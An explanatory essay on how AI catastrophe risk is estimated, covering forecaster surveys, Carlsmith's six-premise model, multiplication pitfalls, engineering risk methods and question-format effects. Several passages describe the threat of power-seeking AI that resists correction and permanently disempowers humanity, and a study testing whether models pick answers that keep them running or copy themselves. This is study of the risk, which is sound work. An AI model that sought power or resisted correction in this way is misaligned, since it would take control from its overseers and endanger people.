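*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's more recent project, LEAP, a monthly survey that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numbers and written reasons. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who works on both projects, argues for repeating such questions. Economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and the record shows how expectations changed.

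Repeating a survey has already revealed a rise in forecasters' average estimates of AI's effect on society. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large that effect would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership can't explain the rise.

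"Expert" has a broader meaning in LEAP than in the XPT's AI results. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

This makes it risky to compare the two projects directly. The XPT's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 2% and 5%. The estimates more likely fell because the institute asked different experts than because experts became less concerned during four years of rapid progress in AI. For 2030 the medians are close, at 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026. But the later forecast covered only about four and a half years, compared with more than eight for the earlier one, so the risk it implies per year is about 50% higher.

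### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth LEAP survey, or Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about AI catastrophe assuming either slow progress up to 2030 (AI remains an assistant) or rapid progress (AI at least equals the best humans, in physical work too). An earlier description of rapid progress, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, includes AI that writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the Wave 9 experts:

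| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

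An overall figure depends on how likely the rapid scenario is. If w is the probability of rapid progress, and every other case counts as slow, the overall risk by 2100 is w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%. The same calculation for each date gives:

| Probability of rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3% | 6% |
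| 75% | 0.77% | 4% | 8% |

Two people who accept all of the experts' conditional figures could therefore report overall risks of 2.8% and 8% by 2100, just because they disagree about the next four years of AI development. The experts' own overall medians match a probability of about 25% for the first two dates and nearly 40% for the third. These medians needn't all match the same probability, because the median of one set of answers can't be calculated exactly from the medians of other sets. LEAP also has a middle scenario, which the table leaves out.

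Finding out what probability the experts give to rapid progress is surprisingly hard. When the institute launched LEAP in 2025, it reported 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the middle. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. The blogger titotal describes the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its wording.

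The two questions can have very different answers. One expert might be certain that the state of AI in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second thinks the rapid scenario has a 23% chance of happening, so the figure can't safely serve as w.

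Later answers from the same panel suggest a lower probability. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, now defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying these gives about 20% by 2039. The rapid scenario is more demanding because it includes physical work, compares AI with the best humans, and must happen nine years sooner. Experts who reasoned consistently should therefore give it well under 20%.

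If the probability of rapid progress is 10%, the calculation above gives 2.8% by 2100, just over half of the experts' overall 5%. The experts may see considerable danger in the middle scenario or in AI that becomes powerful after 2030, or they may not have checked their answers in one month against those they gave in another. Either way, the conditional figures are easier to interpret than the overall one, because readers can supply their own probability of rapid progress.

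The fivefold gap between the scenarios doesn't show how much safer the world would become if governments slowed AI down. Karger and colleagues illustrate the general point in *Reciprocal Scoring* with mask mandates. A forecaster convinced that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Likewise, rapid AI progress by 2030 may coincide with fierce competition between companies and weak regulation, which could account for some of the extra risk.

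Wave 9 also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI catastrophe. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the remaining dangers as substantial on their own. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second as a nuclear one.

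The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from four AI models in September 2026 also varied, from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the condition that AI capabilities grew faster over the following six months than each model had forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The models' record comes from questions very different from a conditional forecast about a catastrophe.

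### Smaller disasters

The groups agree much more about smaller disasters. In Wave 9, the median probability given for the harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050 was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 31% by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

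In the XPT, superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 less than a sixth of the probability that experts did, but here they gave the higher figure. So their doubts in 2022 were about an event that would kill hundreds of millions of people, not about harm from AI in general. Some Wave 9 forecasters gave a reason to treat the two differently: they expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

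## How do models turn several judgements into one small number, and what if the model is wrong?

A model can include, as a separate step, the probability that small disasters will serve as warnings. A reader who disagrees with the forecaster's estimate can change that step and recalculate the total. This isn't possible when a survey records only the forecaster's overall probability.

The best-known model of AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some powerful skill, such as hacking or persuasion, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what power over people would gain them. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system whose objectives differed from what its makers intended would have a reason to gain influence and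 resist correction.

### Six premises

Carlsmith breaks the route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
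| Building safe ones is much harder than building ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith expects a trained system's aims to be hard to control, but gives the third premise only 40%, because developers may be able to train away most of the power-seeking they can see. Companies also have reasons not to release a system they distrust, including lawsuits and regulation. The fifth premise gets 40% because $1 trillion in damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

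In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. The great progress in AI since the original estimate can't account for the whole increase. Even if it were certain that such systems will be affordable and that people will have strong incentives to build them, the product would be 9.9% with the other premises unchanged. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

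The 5% also doesn't cover people using AI to kill on a large scale, or power-seeking systems that somebody releases by accident or builds out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, and calls the product a lower bound.

### Ten points either way

Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of these premises, but changes that small can greatly affect the result. With the last premise left at 95%, raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. The higher result is nearly seven times the lower one.

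The final estimate is most sensitive to the premises with the lowest probabilities. Raising the disempowerment premise from 40% to 50% increases the estimate by a quarter, while raising the last premise from 95% to 100% increases it by only about a twentieth. Someone who is too pessimistic about one of the six premises is probably too pessimistic about the others, so their errors compound instead of partly cancelling out, as unrelated errors would.

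Carlsmith's low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. Drawing each input at random from a range, as "Dissolving AI Risk" also does, narrowed the spread a little but missed some of the ways the inputs could be wrong together.

### The superforecasters' version

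Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the medians in a later post.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
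| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that people can build such systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the remaining steps, their figures multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 25%, a fiftyfold difference. The superforecasters expected people to prevent most of the damage and to contain nearly all of the rest.

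Part of the gap comes from the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which depends largely on what makes the future valuable. Carlsmith sees little reason to defer to forecasters on that question. If the superforecasters had given this premise 95% instead of 40%, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%.

Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, because multiplying a group's medians can produce a number that hardly anyone in the group believes. Suppose a model has two steps. One forecaster gives them 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

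The superforecasters gave an even higher figure when the question was worded differently. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these estimates contribute 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk. The later deadline explains some of the increase. AGI also differs slightly from Carlsmith's systems, but Carlsmith doubts that the definitions alone explain why one was rated half as likely as the other by 2070.

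### Does multiplying make the answer too small?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the method itself biases the result. He thinks people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and give each step something near 50%. Whatever the subject, three steps at 50% multiply to 12.5% and six multiply to about 1.6%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

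Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each about a 50% chance. A low forecast may have been reasonable at the time, but Silver's estimates also implied that Trump would still have only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages after passing the first four. That is more doubtful, because a candidate who has passed four such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.

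*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's main rule for avoiding the mistake, which is to multiply conditional probabilities, imagining at each stage that all the earlier ones happened. Suppose a disaster needs three failures, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each failure has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one, so each has a 50% chance overall. Someone who multiplies 50% three times gets 12.5%, but if the failures are independent within each kind of world, the correct figure is 36.5%.

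The correct answer is almost three times as high. One failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 89%. The probability of disaster is therefore 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%.

Soares believes that Carlsmith's later premises are correlated in a similar way. On this view, few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there may be no warning. Even with a warning, governments might not act on it. COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and Soares predicted that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but cites the world's reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents and expects that an AI system that killed 50 million people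 would lead to research bans. Carlsmith was also considering a higher figure for disempowerment, since a world that had already allowed the first damage would be more likely to let it spread. Doubling that figure to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

The evidence that using more steps lowers the estimate is mixed. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was still about 5%. If Soares were right, it should have been higher. But Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in six steps and could have chosen the new numbers to match. Soares's own quick figures fell from 77% with three steps to 69% with six. This small drop is in the direction he predicted, but it also shows that a six-step estimate can still be high.

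The other half of the objection is that the model leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Soares suggests treating survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions, since a less careful research community might still solve an easy problem. Carlsmith also doubts that routes missing from the original six premises account for anything close to half of the risk. If that is right, including them would less than double the 5% estimate.

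Guessing the total directly doesn't avoid these problems. Some outcomes do need many things to happen, such as Carlsmith's example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who guesses the probability of a catastrophe directly can forget a necessary step, or miss a connection between two steps, without anybody noticing. With a model, critics can at least find the step they dispute. Good Judgment's survey used both methods, asking forecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the number they would have given directly. A large difference is a reason to recheck both.

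### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have multiplied probabilities like this for half a century, in a practice called probabilistic risk assessment. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice's two main tools. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one fault and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

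Suppose a reactor overheats only if both of its pumps fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a power cut that stops both pumps, the total rises to about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from the power cut. An engineer who forgot the shared power supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of eleven, even with perfect data on the pumps.

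The method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. Nobody can do this for an AI system that writes software, gives advice and acts on the internet. Jackson and colleagues summarise a version that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI in 2025. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, opportunities to act and areas of impact. They trace routes from these to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions, which avoids the false precision of a single probability.

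Murray and colleagues (2025) calculate expected damage by multiplying how often people attempt something harmful, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage they do if they succeed. For example, if criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 8%, the expected damage would be $320 million a year. The researchers start from historical data where they can, and ask experts how each input would change if an AI scored better on a test of hacking skills. They then run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range of results.

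A Bayesian network can represent connections between the steps in a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. In the pump example, an arrow would run from the power supply to each pump. New evidence about one part of the network changes the probabilities elsewhere. But the tables grow quickly. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't include loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

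For AI, many of these probabilities have to come from people's judgement because there are few records. Few experts understand both AI and, say, biological weapons, so some researchers have tried using AI models as simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, because the systems giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

Jackson and colleagues drew partly on a workshop with 22 experts, and the problems they list apply to Carlsmith's model as well:

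- Most current models assume that their inputs are independent. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be connected, and an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. The true chance of completing every step is then higher than the product.
- Models cover only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so many of their results may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help people compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe.
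- Most models describe one moment, although attackers, defenders and AI systems all change quickly.
- No catastrophe has occurred against which to check the results.

Researchers can still check parts of a model. In a controlled trial, for instance, they can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's assumption. They can also build several models and compare their results. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage but rank the same safety measure first. That agreement would be enough to choose between measures, but not to tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 5%.

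The two approaches that Jackson and colleagues compare haven't produced an alternative to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Researchers have mostly used them to study cyberattacks, and the results are figures such as the expected damage per year or the chance that a threat exceeds a regulator's limit.

### A small probability that researchers can measure

Some small probabilities in AI depend less on judgement. A developer might test a language model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. If each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the test has only a 1% chance of finding one. Over a million prompts, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

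*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so a prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing instructions for making chlorine gas. The researchers estimate that chance for every prompt in the test, then use the ten highest estimates to work out how the highest chance grows as the number of prompts increases.

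The growth follows a regular pattern. If Q is the highest chance one would expect among n prompts, the method assumes that, for large n:

−log(−log Q) = a × log n + b

The constants a and b come from the test. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of Q by the same proportion. Suppose the highest chance is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, and repeating the step gives 1.7% for 100,000. The developer could therefore predict that a fairly dangerous prompt will turn up before seeing one.

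Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts because they had generated up to 100,000 prompts for each dangerous substance and held most of them back. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

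They also tested for power-seeking, using multiple-choice questions in which one answer gave the AI more power, kept it running or let it copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the AI's highest chance of choosing such an answer across 100,000 sets of background instructions, and were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had pushed that chance above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

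Jones and colleagues predicted only up to about a thousand times the size of their test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompt as the testers, although real attackers adapt. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does when it can act freely. Still, researchers can discover a factor-of-ten error in these predictions by checking them, but nobody can check Carlsmith's disempowerment premise for a similar error. Jones and colleagues also measured only the chance of a bad answer. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from that would take many more steps, most of which would again depend on judgement.

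### When the argument is wrong

A model's result also depends on the model being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster, this is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

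Suppose a careful calculation puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 100,000. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious error and that, if it does, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then:

0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

That is eleven times the calculated figure, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the overall risk, which would still be 1 in 10,000 even if the calculated figure were zero.

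This correction matters mainly when the calculated figure is very small. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's six premises divide up the problem misleadingly, and that the true risk is 5% if they do. The superforecasters' product of 0.2% then rises to about 0.7%, while Carlsmith's own 5.1% hardly changes. Uncertainty about an argument can lower a high estimate as easily as it can raise a moderate one, but an estimate already close to zero cannot fall much further.

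To gauge how often arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the answer. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results.

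Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from an incomplete theory that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Checking could not have corrected his estimate, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth.

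An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough. If a reader puts the chances of this at 99%, 95% and 99.9% respectively, the chance that all three hold is about 94%, leaving a 6% chance of a serious flaw. The arithmetic in Carlsmith's model is trivial, so nearly all of the risk of a flaw comes from the theory and the model. For example, researchers might misunderstand how AI systems come to have objectives, or the six premises might miss the most likely route to disaster.

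The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is wrong, which Ord and colleagues admit is even harder to estimate than the chance of error. In the worked example, it largely determines the answer:

| Risk if the calculation is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 92,000 |

A natural choice is whatever the reader would have believed without the argument. This is easy to judge for some questions, such as whether dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can prove it won't, but there is no known way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. For advanced AI, people's starting points differ enormously, and the formula can't be used to determine who is right. But it does imply that anyone who gives a figure such as one in a million needs to be extremely confident in the argument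 or have a separate reason to think the risk is tiny.

A second argument can supply that reason if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own approach. Suppose the approach would raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who is 90% sure that the approach is mistaken should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

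### Colliders, reactors and the Space Shuttle

Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet stars still exist. An influential calculation based on this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. But the calculation needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

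The collider's safety argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't hidden a real danger. But the experts had missed it in a calculation on which everybody's life might have depended.

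Ord and colleagues then ask what would justify running the newer Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was that it would create dangerous black holes. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying the planet must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk in that case would have to be under 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues see no argument for a figure that low. They praise the report for using several lines of defence. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate. Even if they didn't, cosmic rays should already have made similar ones, and any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The collider has since run for years without harm, roughly as both Ord's group and the report's writers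 would have predicted.

Other calculated risks have been tested more strictly, against the record of a technology that people have used many times. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so that rate would imply about one melted core. At least five have melted: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The comparison is rough, since the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. One tsunami also caused all three Fukushima meltdowns by cutting the power to the cooling systems, much like the power cut that stops both pumps.

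The Space Shuttle is a clearer case. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. Two of the 135 Shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million on the managers' figure and 39% on the engineers'. The worked example also used 1 in 100,000, and allowing for error raised the risk to 1 in 9,000. For the Shuttle, even 1 in 9,000 would have been more than a hundred times too low.

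## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams. Their median estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100, given as percentages, were between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. When the institute asked the same people again in a different way, the medians fell by a factor of more than half a million.

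The second questionnaire gave ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Group and method | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, from AI |
|---|---|---|
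| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, in percent | 5% | 2% |
| Same graduates, "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. Yet the examples had nothing to do with AI.

One possible reading is that the first answers are careless and the second are what people really think. In episode *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger gives an example of how loosely people use percentages. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

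But the second answers are hard to defend too. Laplace's rule, applied to the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, gave about 0.03% per century, which is 5,000 times the graduates' second figure for all causes, 1 in 15 million. Humanity's survival so far can't justify a number that low, and few of the graduates can have had another argument for it.

### Two changes at once

The second questionnaire changed the answer format and added examples, so it is unclear how much of the drop each change caused. Asking people the same question twice may also have suggested to them that their first answer was wrong.

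Randomly assigning people to four groups (percent or "1 in X", each with or without examples) would better separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Commenters on an online forum proposed a simpler version with two groups. One would see the rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning, 0.00001% for the presidency). The other would see only fairly common events written as "1 in X", such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give tiny answers if the examples caused the drop, and the second group should if the format did.

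In one variation, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number left. This suggests that the examples mattered for at least some people. Karger isn't sure how to interpret these responses. The respondents may be very badly calibrated, or they may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, they were picking the bottom of the list rather than estimating a probability, and it would be a mistake to use their answers in a calculation.

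### Why small probabilities move so easily

The answers differ partly because each format makes some probabilities easier to express than others. When asked in percent, the graduates may have rounded tiny probabilities to 0% or 1%, as some AI researchers probably did. The "1 in X" format makes high probabilities hard to express. If X is a whole number, the highest answer short of certainty is 1 in 2, so someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely can't give that answer.

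One critic of the survey remarked that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" sounds like a high one, though they are equal. People who mean "possible, but extremely unlikely" may therefore give very different numbers depending on whether they are asked for a percentage or a "1 in X" figure.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. We don't know how many graduates made this mistake, but one who did, and who thought AI was more dangerous than lightning, might have written a number larger than 300,000 and so reported a smaller risk than they intended.

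Answers can also be affected by anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. Both of the graduates' later medians are within a factor of three of the presidential example. Even a form with no examples can supply a starting point. In one experiment, people estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. Those who chose between "first" and "not first" gave 38% on average, while those who spread their answer over all four ranks gave about 25%. Both groups seem to have started from an even split between the options. For a yes-or-no question about extinction, an even split is 50%, far above one in a million.

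Asking about a small risk also changes how much weight people give it. Morris and the institute (2023) explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly ignore very unlikely events, but overweight them once prompted to think about them. They call this a "Heisenberg effect" because the measurement disturbs the thing measured. The effect may be stronger for vivid risks, and decades of films have made an AI catastrophe easy for most people to imagine. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

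People's answers may not match their behaviour. According to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events in their judgments, yet give those events too little weight when making repeated choices. The mismatch was different in its field study, where, immediately after a suicide bombing, people believed the risk had gone down but acted more cautiously.

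Zhang and Maloney found a mathematical pattern in such errors, which the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes. When people estimate frequencies from memory or from what they see, their errors follow the logarithm of the odds. Write L(p) for ln[p/(1 − p)]. Then roughly:

L(estimate) = γ × L(true probability) + (1 − γ) × L(p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability that people get right, and γ measures how much they shift all other probabilities towards it. If γ is 1, there is no distortion. The table shows the distortion for γ = 0.5 and p₀ = 50%, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

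| True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |

This distortion inflates the smallest probabilities by the largest factor. A person with it would overstate a 10% risk by a factor of 2.5 and a one in a million risk by a factor of 1,000. But it would raise 1 in 30 million only to about 1 in 5,500, which is still far below 2%. γ would have to be about 0.23 to account for the gap between the graduates' two answers. It seems more likely that most of them had no settled number in mind and based their answer on what the form showed them.

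### Are experts affected as much?

When critics raised this problem online, an employee of the institute replied in a personal capacity that it probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views about these risks, so the format of the question was less likely to change their answers. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, so switching from percentages to odds should confuse them less often.

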